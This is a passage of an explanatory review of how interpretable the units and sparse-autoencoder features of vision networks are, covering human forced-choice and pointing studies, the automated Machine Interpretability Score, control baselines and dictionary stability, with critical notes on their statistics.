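Synthetic pictures helped people less than photographs did for all seven networks on which the researchers tested both. People did significantly better with the robust ResNet-50's synthetic pictures, which are less noisy, than with those of any other network except GoogLeNet. Even for the robust ResNet-50, photographs helped far more.

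In the two CLIP models, units' interpretability scores rose strongly from early layers to late ones, while most other models had no clear trend. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that training on very large datasets may make later layers easier to understand but earlier ones harder. If so, averaging over the whole network would hide the improvement in later layers, and studying only the last layers would exaggerate how much the network as a whole had improved.

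### What happens with less extreme photographs

To test whether a score of 80% means that people understand these units fairly well, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the experiment on ResNet-50 and its CLIP version with less extreme queries. The example images stayed the same, but the strong query now came from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile of the unit's activations, and the weak query from the low end.

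Scores dropped sharply at the first step, the 99th percentile, even though a photograph there still activates the unit more strongly than 99% of ImageNet images do. They fell further at the next steps. With synthetic examples, people already scored close to chance at the 99th percentile. The units that people found easiest in the standard task did not reliably stay easy.

The examples could mislead if a unit responds to one thing at its highest activations and to another at moderately high ones. The researchers looked for separate peaks in the distribution of activations and found only a smooth decline. This makes a sudden change in what a unit responds to less likely, but a unit could still respond to a mix of features without producing separate peaks.

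People learned to recognise what a unit responds to most strongly, but this didn't help them much with ordinary photographs. This limitation is more serious than any difference between the models, and it applies to both networks tested, even though one was trained on 1.3 million labelled images and the other on 400 million captions.

### Replacing the person with a similarity score

The human study cost about $12,000 and covered a tiny fraction of the units in nine models. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the same task in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024). Their Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is based on the assumption that a person solves the task by comparing each query with the two sets of examples.

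The comparison uses DreamSim, a measure of how alike two images look. DreamSim passes both images through several vision networks, which its makers adjusted to match people's judgements of similarity. Let $E^+$ be the strongly activating examples, $E^-$ the weakly activating ones, and $s(q,E)$ the average similarity between a query $q$ and the images in a set. For a strong query $q^+$ and a weak query $q^-$, the probability of a correct answer is

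$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 0.5. The MIS of a unit is the average of $p$ over 20 pairs of queries. The constant $\alpha$ is the only value the researchers fitted to human answers, using 5% of the units in the 2023 dataset. They give it as 0.16, but multiplying by such a small number could not produce their reported scores near 1, so they presumably divide by it.

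Here is an invented example:

| Average similarity | To strongly activating examples | To weakly activating examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strong query | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Weak query | 0.38 | 0.45 |

The strong query is 0.25 closer to the strongly activating examples than to the weakly activating ones, and the weak query is 0.07 closer to the weakly activating ones. These add up to 0.32. Dividing by 0.16 gives 2, and $\sigma(2)$ is 0.88.

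### How well does the MIS match people?

For individual units, the correlation between the MIS and the human scores was 0.80. The researchers estimated that even a perfect measure would reach 0.82, because each human score is based on only around 30 answers and is therefore noisy. Replacing DreamSim with one older similarity measure lowered the correlation to 0.50, and with another to 0.70.

The correlation was 0.98 for averages over whole models. However, the comparison included the harder versions of the task for two of the models, and the low scores on those versions widen the range, which makes a high correlation easier to obtain.

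As a stronger test, the researchers used the MIS to predict results for GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 units that nobody had tested. They chose the 42 units with the highest MIS and the 42 with the lowest in each network, then tested 236 people on them. People scored far better on the high-MIS units than on randomly chosen ones, and worse on the low-MIS units. The correlation between the MIS and people's scores on this new data was 0.85. The MIS therefore predicts how well people do on the forced-choice task, at least with ImageNet photographs and networks like these.

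### 835 models

Zimmermann and colleagues then computed the MIS for more than 70 million units in 835 models, all trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet. In their online summary, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (2024), they estimate that the same comparison with human participants would have cost around one billion dollars.

GoogLeNet ranked first. The models' averages ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and the differences came mostly from the worst units. The best units scored around 0.95 in nearly every model, but some models also had a large group of units that scored barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing. A researcher who selects clear units to study could find good examples in any of these models and miss the difference between them.

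More accurate models tended to have a lower MIS, with a correlation of roughly −0.5 to −0.6. This means that differences in accuracy account for only about a quarter to a third of the variation. Some accurate models did nearly as well as GoogLeNet. For each model in the table below, no other model in the study was better on both measures:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | Average MIS |
|---|---|---|
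| GoogLeNet | 69.2% | 0.908 |
| ResNet-50 with group normalisation | 81.2% | 0.901 |
| EVA-02 Small, a vision transformer | 85.7% | 0.890 |
| CAFormer-B36, which combines convolution and attention | 88.1% | 0.864 |

The ResNet-50 is 12 points more accurate than GoogLeNet and only 0.007 lower on the MIS, so a large gain in accuracy doesn't have to make single units much harder to interpret. The models also differ in design, size and training data, and any of these could explain the overall trend.

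Another set of automated measures gives somewhat different results. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that ViTs usually score lower than other models, and so do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks. The ViT result agrees with the 2023 human study, while the convolutional result conflicts with the idea that accuracy itself makes a network harder to understand.

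### Changes during training

The 835 models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of accuracy, so Zimmermann and colleagues also followed one ResNet-50 through 100 epochs, or passes over ImageNet. The untrained network already had an MIS above 0.5, and its units seemed to respond largely to colour. The average MIS rose to about 0.93 during the first epoch, mostly because of the later layers, then declined for the rest of training while accuracy kept improving.

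The researchers think that a network first learns simple features, such as colours and basic shapes, because these bring the quickest gains. Blue, for example, makes a fish more likely. They think it later replaces these with more complicated features that are better for classification but harder to recognise. The units with the largest drops in MIS fit this explanation. After the first epoch, the photographs that activated them had something obvious in common, but by the end of training they didn't.

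This is better evidence of a trade-off than the comparison between models, because the architecture and the dataset stay the same. But it comes from one network, and it doesn't show that a newer design will be less interpretable than an older one when both are fully trained.

### Depth and width

Across models, the MIS is high in the earliest layers, dips within the first fifth of the network, then climbs steadily before dropping again in the last tenth. Wider layers also tend to have a higher MIS, as the superposition argument predicts.

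The published correlations make both effects look stronger than they are. For convolutional and linear layers, the correlation between width and MIS is 0.94 when calculated from the averages of five groups of layers, but 0.26 without the grouping. For depth, it is 0.85 with grouping and 0.38 without. Averaging removes most of the variation between layers, so the trends, though real, are a poor guide to any particular layer. Depth and width are also related, because networks often get wider towards the end.

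In a smaller experiment, the researchers computed the MIS for features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead of units. In a GoogLeNet layer that already averaged 0.912, the SAE made little difference. In a less interpretable ResNet-50 layer, the average rose from 0.854 to as much as 0.922 with an SAE that had ten times as many features as the layer had units. The network was unchanged, so the improvement came entirely from the SAE. Two layers are too few to generalise from, but part of GoogLeNet's lead may exist only when researchers examine individual units.

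### The 2026 control experiment

The forced-choice task has a shortcut. If all the weakly activating examples show corn and one of the queries also shows corn, a person can pick the other query without knowing what the unit responds to. The 2024 paper acknowledges this. Colin and colleagues, who designed different tasks for their study of foundation models, measured how much the shortcut helps.

The researchers repeated the task for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, keeping the weakly activating examples but replacing the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of each unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what the unit responds to. If people could succeed only by understanding what activates the unit, they should have scored 50%, the chance level. They scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, both significantly above chance.

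In the original study, ResNet-50 scored 83% and ViT-B/32 scored 80%. Subtracting the new baselines leaves 23 points for ResNet-50 and about 26 for ViT-B/32, which reverses their order.

Subtraction isn't the only reasonable correction, though. A model with a higher baseline also has less room to improve. Suppose people understand a share $u$ of the units and always answer correctly for those, and for the rest they do only as well as the baseline $b$. Their total score is then $u + (1-u)b$, so a score of $S$ gives

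$$u = \frac{S-b}{1-b}$$

For ResNet-50, $u$ is 0.23/0.40, or 57.5%, and for ViT-B/32 it is 0.264/0.464, or 56.9%, so the two models are nearly tied on this calculation. The baselines also come from new participants, and the original gap was only three points, well below the ten that the 2023 study treated as meaningful. The control is therefore good evidence that the old ranking is unreliable, but not that ViT-B/32 is easier to understand than ResNet-50.

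Nobody has measured baselines for the other seven models. If GoogLeNet's is high, its lead could disappear as well. Three findings of the 2023 study still hold. People do learn something from the strongly activating examples, since both models scored more than 20 points above their baselines. No newer model showed a large, obvious improvement. Scores also fell sharply when the queries were less extreme. Some of that fall may come from the shortcut, which probably works less well when the weak query is less extreme. But people could still see the strongly activating examples, and these weren't enough for them to predict ordinary activations.

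The MIS has the same weakness, because its formula rewards the shortcut directly. The terms inside the brackets can be rearranged as

$$\big[s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^-,E^+)\big] + \big[s(q^-,E^-) - s(q^+,E^-)\big]$$

The first bracket uses only the strongly activating examples, and the second uses only the weakly activating ones. In the invented example above, the brackets equal 0.22 and 0.10. If the strongly activating examples were useless, the first bracket would be zero, but the probability of a correct answer would still be 0.65.

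The two human baselines differ by 6.4 points, which matters because the average scores of all 835 models span only about 11. If other models' baselines vary as much, that variation could explain much of the ranking and perhaps some of the correlation with accuracy. Computing an MIS baseline for every model would take little work, since it only requires replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of each unit's range. Until someone does this, the MIS is more trustworthy for finding the clearest and least clear units within a model than for ranking models. The decline in MIS during training is also somewhat more trustworthy than the ranking, although the baseline could change as a network learns.

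### Why Network Dissection shows a rise

Network Dissection doesn't use the forced-choice task, so the control experiment doesn't affect its results. Its score rises from AlexNet to ResNet mainly because it counts how many concepts a layer covers, whereas the later studies estimate how easy a typical unit is to recognise.

Suppose an older network's last layer has 256 units and detectors for 60 different concepts, while a newer one has 2,048 units and detectors for 200. The number of concepts has more than tripled, but the number per 100 units has fallen from about 23 to 10. Someone looking for a unit that detects bicycles is more likely to find one in the newer network, but a unit picked at random from that network may well be harder to interpret.

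The studies also looked at different layers. In Network Dissection, Bau and colleagues ranked networks by their last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common, while the later studies averaged over layers throughout each network. If newer models became easier to interpret in their later layers but harder in their earlier ones, as the CLIP results suggest, Network Dissection could show an improvement while an average over layers showed no change.

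The two measures also give high scores to different kinds of feature. A hundred units that respond to blue could all do well on the forced-choice task, because blue photographs are easy to spot, but they would add at most one concept in Network Dissection. The difference is visible during training. Bau and colleagues found that object and part detectors began to appear in an AlexNet after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, roughly one pass through its 2.4 million photographs. The average MIS of the ResNet-50 peaked at about the same stage and then fell. The two networks had different designs and datasets, but training plausibly replaces simple, obvious features with detectors for a wider variety of objects and parts, which would raise the Network Dissection score and lower the MIS.

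The dates of the models explain less of the disagreement. The 2023 human study didn't include AlexNet, so it is compatible with Olah's impression that GoogLeNet is easier to understand than AlexNet, which Network Dissection supports. Models could have become easier to understand until about 2014 and then stopped improving. But Network Dissection also ranks VGG-16 and ResNet-152 above GoogLeNet, while the MIS ranks GoogLeNet above every VGG and ResNet among the 835 models. Whether the trend after GoogLeNet goes up or down therefore depends on the measure.

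## Are today's foundation models easier to understand than earlier supervised ones?

The human studies up to 2023 included CLIP but not DINOv2, DINOv3 or SigLIP, and tested single units. In a study published in May 2026, Colin and colleagues compared these four foundation models with two supervised ViTs, using features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). People found the foundation models' features harder to locate and describe than those of the supervised ViT of the same size. The difference is large for SigLIP and DINOv2 but much less certain for CLIP and DINOv3.

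### Six transformers and 559 photographs

The supervised models are ViT-S and ViT-B, the Small and Base sizes of the vision transformer. All four foundation models are Base versions, so only ViT-B matches them in size. The researchers trained a separate SAE for each model, using patch tokens from the last layer of the foundation models and the second-to-last layer of the supervised ones. ViT-S's tokens are half as wide as the other models', so its SAE has half as many features.

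To choose features that do similar jobs in each model, the researchers took one ImageNet photograph for each of 559 broad categories covering the 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier on top of each model and used gradient times input to estimate how much each feature contributed to the classifier's answer. For each photograph, they kept the three most important features from each model. A photograph of a mud turtle, for example, gives the three features from each model that matter most for recognising mud turtles.

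The same feature can be important for several photographs. Excluding "dense" features, which are active on most images, CLIP had 545 different features and ViT-B had 1,305. A pilot on 80 DINOv2 units had suggested that testing more features gives a more reliable average than testing each one repeatedly. The main study therefore collected only about 1.5 clicks per feature, which is enough to compare models but not to judge individual features.

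For each feature, participants saw a synthetic picture made with MACO, nine photographs that strongly activate the feature, and a RISE heatmap for each photograph.

### Scoring a click

In the pointing task, which measures localizability, people click where they expect the feature to be in a new photograph. The researchers compute a smoothed RISE heatmap for that photograph and look up its value at the click. Let $p$ be the share of pixels with a lower value than the clicked one, and $p_\mu$ the share of pixels below the heatmap's mean. The score is

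$$s = \begin{cases} 0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p < p_\mu \\[2ex] 0.5 + 0.5\,\dfrac{p - p_\mu}{1 - p_\mu} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a feature responds to bicycle wheels, and 60% of the pixels in its heatmap are below the heatmap's mean. Someone clicks on the front wheel, where the value is higher than at 90% of pixels. The score for that click is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6), or 0.875. A click on the brick wall, where the value is higher than at only 30% of pixels, would score 0.25. A model's localizability is its median score, given here as a percentage.

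Colin and colleagues write that random clicking scores 0.5 on average for any feature, but this is true only if exactly half the pixels are below the mean. In the example, 60% of random clicks would score 0.25 on average and the other 40% would score 0.75, which gives 0.45 overall. A heatmap with one small bright spot has even more pixels below its mean, so random clicks on it score lower still. Models with more concentrated features scored higher in the study despite this disadvantage, so the error probably makes the differences between models look smaller than they are.

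### Scoring a description

The other task measures semanticity by having people describe the feature in a short sentence and rate their confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers sampled about 300 features per model, spread evenly across the range of localizability scores.

They score each description's plausibility by how well it matches the parts of the photographs that the heatmaps highlight. They cut a 96×96-pixel square around the highest point of each of the nine heatmaps, encode the squares and the description with CLIP, and average the cosine similarities. Descriptions of the wrong feature score about 0.19. Using small squares helps more precise descriptions score higher. For example, "stingray's bulging eyes" scores 0.29 and "stingray" scores 0.26 on the squares, but both score 0.31 on the whole photographs.

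A revision in October 2026 added a second score, agreement, which uses a language embedding to measure how closely people's descriptions of the same feature match. Agreement doesn't depend on an image model, but people can agree on a wrong description.

CLIP was used to score plausibility but is also one of the models being compared, so the researchers repeated the scoring with six other image–text models. All six ranked ViT-B first among the Base models and SigLIP last, even when SigLIP did the scoring. The order in between was less stable. BLIP, for example, placed CLIP well below both DINO models.

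### What the study found

The researchers recruited about 440 people online and analysed the 377 who passed the practice trials and attention checks and finished in a reasonable time. Of these, 228 did the pointing task and 149 wrote descriptions. Together they gave about 13,400 responses, including 4,470 descriptions. The accuracies in the table come from a short paper on the same pointing data by Colin, Oliver and Serre, *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?*

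| Model | Localizability | Plausibility | Confidence (1–5) | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 3.61 | 78.9% |
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 3.43 | 78.2% |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 3.51 | 78.2% |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 3.41 | 83.9% |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 3.38 | 80.0% |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 3.68 | 84.0% |

ViT-B scored significantly higher than every foundation model on both tasks. Plausibility scores are best measured from the chance level of 0.19. DINOv2 scored 0.069 above chance and ViT-B scored 0.083 above, so DINOv2's margin is about a sixth smaller.

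ViT-S scores higher than the foundation models on plausibility but nearly the same as CLIP and DINOv3 on localizability. The May version of the paper claimed that every foundation model scored below the supervised baselines. The October version claims only that foundation models score below supervised models of the same size.

That leaves ViT-B as the only supervised model in the main comparison. Thousands of responses can show that this network scores higher than CLIP, but not that supervised networks in general do. Another ViT-B, trained with different settings or from different random starting weights, might score several points higher or lower.

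The foundation models also differ a lot from one another. DINOv3 scores 8.6 points above DINOv2, and CLIP scores 8.3 points above SigLIP, although the models in each pair learned in broadly similar ways. Both gaps are larger than the 6.3-point gap between ViT-B and CLIP. Whether a model is a foundation model is therefore a fairly weak predictor of how easy its features are to locate.

### People were most confident about DINOv2

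People were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 came last on localizability and second to last on plausibility. They were least confident about SigLIP's features, and SigLIP also scored badly. Across the six models, average confidence correlated only weakly with localizability (0.04) and plausibility (0.22).

The averages for confidence span just 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so DINOv2's lead is small. But the result is a reason for caution when researchers judge by eye whether a model's features make sense. As Colin and colleagues note, researchers often treat DINOv2 as a reference for interpretable representations. The example photographs for its features may well suggest an obvious explanation that is wrong or incomplete.

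*From Interpretability Methods to Interpretable Models* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) argues that researchers have to measure whether independent evaluators can understand a model, since experts may only confirm what they already expect. It concludes that researchers can't infer this understanding from the quality of their tools.

### Are more capable models harder to understand?

Colin and colleagues compared the interpretability scores with performance on three tasks. The first was ImageNet classification. The second was segmentation, which means labelling every pixel of an image, and the third was grouping, which means telling whether two patches belong to the same object. None of the correlations was statistically significant (p-values in brackets):

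| Task | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | −0.48 (0.33) | −0.60 (0.21) | −0.48 (0.33) |
| Segmentation | −0.54 (0.27) | −0.77 (0.07) | −0.69 (0.13) |
| Grouping | 0.12 (0.82) | 0.09 (0.87) | −0.12 (0.82) |

Six models are too few to support the researchers' conclusion that capability and interpretability are largely independent, with no trade-off between them. With six models, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.81 to be statistically significant, and the 95% confidence interval around −0.48 runs from roughly −0.93 to 0.54. The data are therefore compatible with a strong trade-off, no relationship or a moderate positive one. All six correlations with classification and segmentation are negative, but they are not independent of each other because they come from the same models.

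The paper calls these Spearman correlations, which compare only the models' ranks. But with the accuracies in the earlier table, −0.48 is the Pearson correlation between accuracy and localizability, which uses the actual values. The Spearman correlation is about −0.75, and it would be −0.55 if CLIP and DINOv3, which are 0.1 points apart on localizability, swapped ranks.

Comparing individual pairs of models gives better evidence that capability doesn't determine interpretability. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are equally accurate on ImageNet, but DINOv3's features are much easier to locate. SigLIP is slightly more accurate than CLIP but scores far lower on interpretability. So a developer choosing between equally capable models could get a much more interpretable one, even if capability and interpretability trade off on average.

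### The test may favour models trained on ImageNet

ImageNet is involved in nearly every step of the study. The supervised models learned to predict its labels, and the SAEs learned their features from its photographs. The researchers chose features by their importance for classifying ImageNet images, and the participants looked at ImageNet images.

This could help the supervised models in two ways. Their features may fit ImageNet's categories unusually well, and people have words for most of those categories. Their most important features may also tend to be on the main object in the photograph, so someone who clicked on that object would often be right without understanding the feature. The older forced-choice task had a similar shortcut. Running the same control here, with uninformative examples, would show how many points of each model's score come from people guessing where the object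 is.

Choosing features by their importance for classification may also misrepresent the foundation models. Fel and colleagues found that the DINOv2 features that matter most for segmentation encode local spatial structure, unlike the off-object "Elsewhere" features that often matter for classification. People might find DINOv2 easier to understand if researchers chose its features by their importance for segmentation. The supervised models could also be easier to understand under that choice, so researchers would need to retest all six models.

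The study doesn't provide much evidence about other kinds of model either. All six of its models are transformers, so it doesn't compare foundation models with AlexNet, GoogLeNet or any other convolutional network. It also tests only the last layer that represents the image. In the 2023 study, CLIP's units were easiest to understand in the late layers, so this choice probably favours CLIP, if anything. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that the gap might disappear or reverse in larger models, and the largest DINOv3 has about 80 times as many parameters as the Base version.

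### The heatmap as the answer key

If RISE works less well for some models, people could understand a feature, click in the right place and still get a low score.

To check this, the researchers rescored the same clicks with a second attribution method, HSIC, named after the measure of dependence that CKA also uses. Like RISE, it hides parts of the image, but it measures how strongly the feature's activation depends on whether each region is visible. The two methods mostly agree on where a feature is. When the researchers treated the highest point of each HSIC map as a click, the median RISE score of these points was between 0.89 and 0.95, depending on the model.

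| Model | Scored with RISE | Scored with HSIC |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 73.8 |
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 69.2 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 72.2 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 72.4 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 57.8 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 64.9 |

Colin and colleagues say this shows that the main pattern isn't specific to RISE. That is fair for the top and bottom of the ranking, where ViT-B still comes first and SigLIP and DINOv2 still come last. But ViT-B's lead over DINOv3 shrinks from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S falls below both DINOv3 and CLIP. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores is 0.71, which is not significant with six models.

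Scores fell for every model, probably in part because people had studied RISE heatmaps before they clicked. A fairer check would show one group RISE maps and another group HSIC maps, then score each group with both methods. Even then, both methods could produce misleading maps for a model that handles missing regions badly, because both rely on hiding parts of the image.

The description task helps here because its agreement score doesn't use a heatmap as the answer, although participants still see heatmaps. The models' median plausibility and localizability scores correlate at 0.84, so people tend to do badly on the same models in both tasks. Plausibility still depends partly on RISE, because the researchers used the heatmap's peak to decide where to cut out the squares. The scores hardly changed when they used whole photographs instead, so a problem with the heatmaps is less likely to explain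 the low scores of SigLIP and DINOv2.

### What the autoencoders leave out

The SAEs capture some of the six models better than others. They reproduce 71–72% of the variance in the activations of the two supervised ViTs, 73% for CLIP, 80% for DINOv2, 82% for DINOv3 and 90% for SigLIP.

Colin and colleagues point out that poor reconstruction can't explain the foundation models' low scores, because those models' SAEs reconstruct better than the supervised models' SAEs. They add that ViT-S and ViT-B have nearly identical reconstruction but differ by 5.7 points on localizability.

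But the bias could work in the opposite direction. ViT-B's SAE fails to reconstruct more than a quarter of the variance in the model's activations, compared with a tenth for SigLIP's. If the missing part is harder to understand than the rest, people saw an unusually easy selection of ViT-B's features. Across the six models, reconstruction and localizability correlate at −0.76, which is not significant but is at least as strong as most of the correlations with capability. Training SAEs that all reconstruct the same share of the variance would remove this difference, though they would need different numbers of active features.

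The ranking could also depend on the SAEs' random starting weights, so the researchers trained a second SAE on each model. They counted a feature as stable if the second SAE had a feature with a cosine similarity to it above 0.5. For DINOv2, 84% of features were stable, and for ViT-B 80%, but only about half were for CLIP and DINOv3. When the researchers kept only the stable features, no model's score changed by more than 3.3 points, and both supervised models still scored higher than all four foundation models. Random variation between SAEs therefore doesn't seem to explain the ranking.

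### Superhuman features and other explanations

Colin and colleagues suggest that "superhuman" features, which don't match human categories, may explain the foundation models' low scores. They argue that training on captions can't be the cause, because the gap appears both in models trained with text and in models trained without it. All four foundation models were trained for general use on very large datasets.

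This explanation fits SigLIP and DINOv2, whose features people struggled both to locate and to describe. It fits CLIP and DINOv3 less well. The study tested features that matter for ImageNet classification, and CLIP is no more accurate on ImageNet than the supervised ViTs, so there is little reason to call its features superhuman in this setting. DINOv3 is as accurate as DINOv2 and was trained on about twelve times as many images, yet people did much better with it.

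Another possible explanation is that some foundation models have diffuse features, which are hard to click on or name even if they represent something ordinary. DINOv3's training encourages more local features, which could explain why it scores higher than DINOv2.

The "Elsewhere" features are hard to guess, but they may not explain DINOv2's low scores, and might even raise its localizability. Covering the cat in a photograph makes such a feature disappear, so the RISE heatmap may highlight the cat. People who click on the cat would then get a high score, even though they would wrongly think the feature represents the cat's presence at that spot. To find out how Elsewhere features affect the results, someone would have to identify them among the tested features and compare their scores with the rest.

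What would help depends on which of these explanations is right. If the features are outside human categories, better heatmaps and more examples won't make much difference. If they are ordinary but diffuse, or if people misread the heatmaps, showing both where a feature is active and which regions it depends on could raise the scores without any change to the model.

### Other evidence from 2026

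No independent team seems to have repeated the pointing task with people yet. The closest thing to a replication is the same group's *Does Human-Alignment Benefit Interpretability?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026), which analysed responses from 119 people who did the task with DINOv2, DINOv3 and a version of DINOv2 fine-tuned on human similarity judgements. DINOv2 scored 71.2 and DINOv3 78.1, close to the models' scores in the larger study.

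However, this analysis found no significant difference between DINOv2 and DINOv3. Its statistical model accounts for some people being better at the task and some photographs being easier. The tests in the May version of the larger study treat responses as independent, which can make differences look more certain than they are. Since a seven-point gap was not significant in the stricter analysis, the six-point gap between ViT-B and CLIP or DINOv3 may not be reliable either. Applying the stricter analysis to all six models would settle this without new participants.

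Chiaburu and colleagues compared similar models with an automated test. A captioning model describes each square of a 4×4 grid over an image. A language model reads the captions and the feature's activations for five strongly activating images and guesses what the feature represents. It then uses that guess to predict the activations in ten other images from their captions, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real activations. These are the average scores on a subset of ImageNet:

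| Type of SAE | DINOv2 | Supervised ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with a penalty on activity | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| TopK | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| Matching pursuit, which picks features one at a time | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.32 |

The ranking of the models changes with the type of SAE. Across three datasets and three types of SAE, the supervised ViT came first in one of nine comparisons and last in six. This conflicts with the human study, where ViT-B was clearly ahead of both DINOv2 and SigLIP.

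The automated test is weaker evidence. The DINOv2 model was a Small version, while the ViT and SigLIP had wider tokens. The TopK SAEs kept a fifth of their 12,288 features active on each patch, about 2,460, so their features could be very different from those in the human study, where 38 were active. Captions also lose visual detail, so a low score may mean only that the captioning model didn't mention what the feature responds to. To validate the test, Chiaburu and colleagues asked 16 people about two features. The correlation between the language model's scores and people's scores on 14 images was 0.62 (confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

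A second automated measure in the same study, the monosemanticity score, gives the opposite result. It measures how similar a feature's activating images are to one another, and it ranks the supervised ViT first in all nine comparisons. But the researchers used a different network to measure similarity for each model: ViT for DINOv2, SigLIP for ViT, and DINOv2 for SigLIP. Some networks give higher similarities than others to the same pairs of images, so the ranking may depend more on the network used to measure similarity than on the model being scored.

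## How should generations of models be compared fairly?

Rankings of vision models can change when researchers read the models in a different basis, train a different sparse autoencoder (SAE) or use a different score. Each problem has at least a partial remedy. Most studies also test too few models to support a claim about a whole generation.

### Single units can hide a difference

In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared VGG-16 and ResNet-50 twice, once with single units and once with directions from a learned dictionary. For each of 80 units per network, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most, factorised the layer's activations on them into ten directions, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest. Each unit was therefore paired with a direction that responded to similar photographs and mattered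 at least as much to the network's decisions.

People then did the forced-choice task. To make its shortcut less useful, the researchers matched the categories of the two sets of examples where possible. If the strongly activating photographs showed monkeys, for example, the weakly activating ones did too.

| | Single units | Dictionary directions | Gain from the dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 77.1% | 81.5% | 4.4 |
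| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 85.1% | 8.9 |
| ResNet-50 minus VGG-16 | −0.9 | 3.6 | 4.5 |

With single units, the two networks were about equal. With the dictionary, people did significantly better on ResNet-50 (p = 0.016, apparently one-sided). Before the researchers matched the categories, the dictionary's gain for ResNet-50 was only 4.7 points, so the shortcut had hidden some of its benefit.

The likely reason is that ResNet-50 has more superposition. To measure how far a direction $d$ is spread over a layer's $p$ units, the researchers used

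$$H(d) = \frac{\sqrt{p} - \lVert d\rVert_1/\lVert d\rVert_2}{\sqrt{p} - 1}$$

where $\lVert d\rVert_1$ adds up the sizes of the entries and $\lVert d\rVert_2$ is the length of the direction. The score is 1 for a single unit and 0 for a direction spread evenly over the whole layer. In a layer with four units, the direction (1, 1, 0, 0) scores 0.59. The average was 0.45 for VGG-16 and 0.40 for ResNet-50, so ResNet-50's directions were more spread out. But the score also depends on the width of the layer. A direction spread evenly over 16 units scores 0.57 in a layer of 64 units and 0.86 in a layer of 512, so the difference between the networks is only suggestive.

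Two networks are enough to show that the basis can change a comparison, but not how often it does. The factorisation also requires non-negative activations, so it can't be used on a ViT's tokens. A study of both convolutional networks and transformers therefore needs another method, such as an SAE. It should also test single units, so that readers can see how much of any difference comes from the basis.

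### Would a second dictionary give the same answer?

An SAE starts from random weights, so two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn different features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) reports a stability of only about 0.5 for TopK SAEs trained on DINOv2 with four different seeds, where 1 means identical dictionaries. Stability also varies between models, as the second set of SAEs in the 2026 study of six transformers showed.

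As a remedy, *Archetypal SAE* proposes building every direction as a weighted average of representative data points found by a clustering algorithm. This seemed to make dictionaries much more stable. But Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that all the runs had started from the same cluster centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training began. They repeated the test on a small language model with different random starting points. After 50 million tokens, the average distance between two archetypal dictionaries was about 0.35, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs. A useful test of stability should check whether runs that start far apart move closer together.

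Cosine similarity can also make dictionaries look more alike than they are. Suppose two features point in opposite directions, (0, 1) and (0, −1), but both are added to a large average activation of (10, 0). The results, (10, 1) and (10, −1), have a cosine similarity of 0.98. For DINOv2, Brzozowski and Chung measured an average similarity of 0.30 between cluster centres, which fell to about zero once they subtracted the mean activation. A model could therefore seem more stable than another only because its average activation is larger. Subtracting each model's mean before comparing them removes this effect.

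For *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on one layer of the language model GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in other runs. A feature counted as reappearing if another run had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, features reappeared about 75% of the time, but most reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many of them damaged the reconstruction less. Together, though, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run. If a feature is missing from a second dictionary, the second SAE may therefore only have divided up the same region differently.

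This suggests training several SAEs per model and testing people on the features that reappear. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from many runs, removed duplicates and built new SAEs from the most reliable features. These SAEs reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary ones. *Aligned Training* (2026) instead changes how SAEs are trained and reports better agreement between seeds. Both results come from language models. In a comparison of vision models, dropping the unstable features would remove more of some dictionaries than others, so researchers should also report how much of each model's activations the remaining features explain.

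### Random dictionaries and untrained networks

Even a stable dictionary with a low reconstruction error may not contain the features the model uses. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some common and some rare. All four types of SAE they tested explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common. TopK, the type that the 2026 vision study used, recovered 43%.

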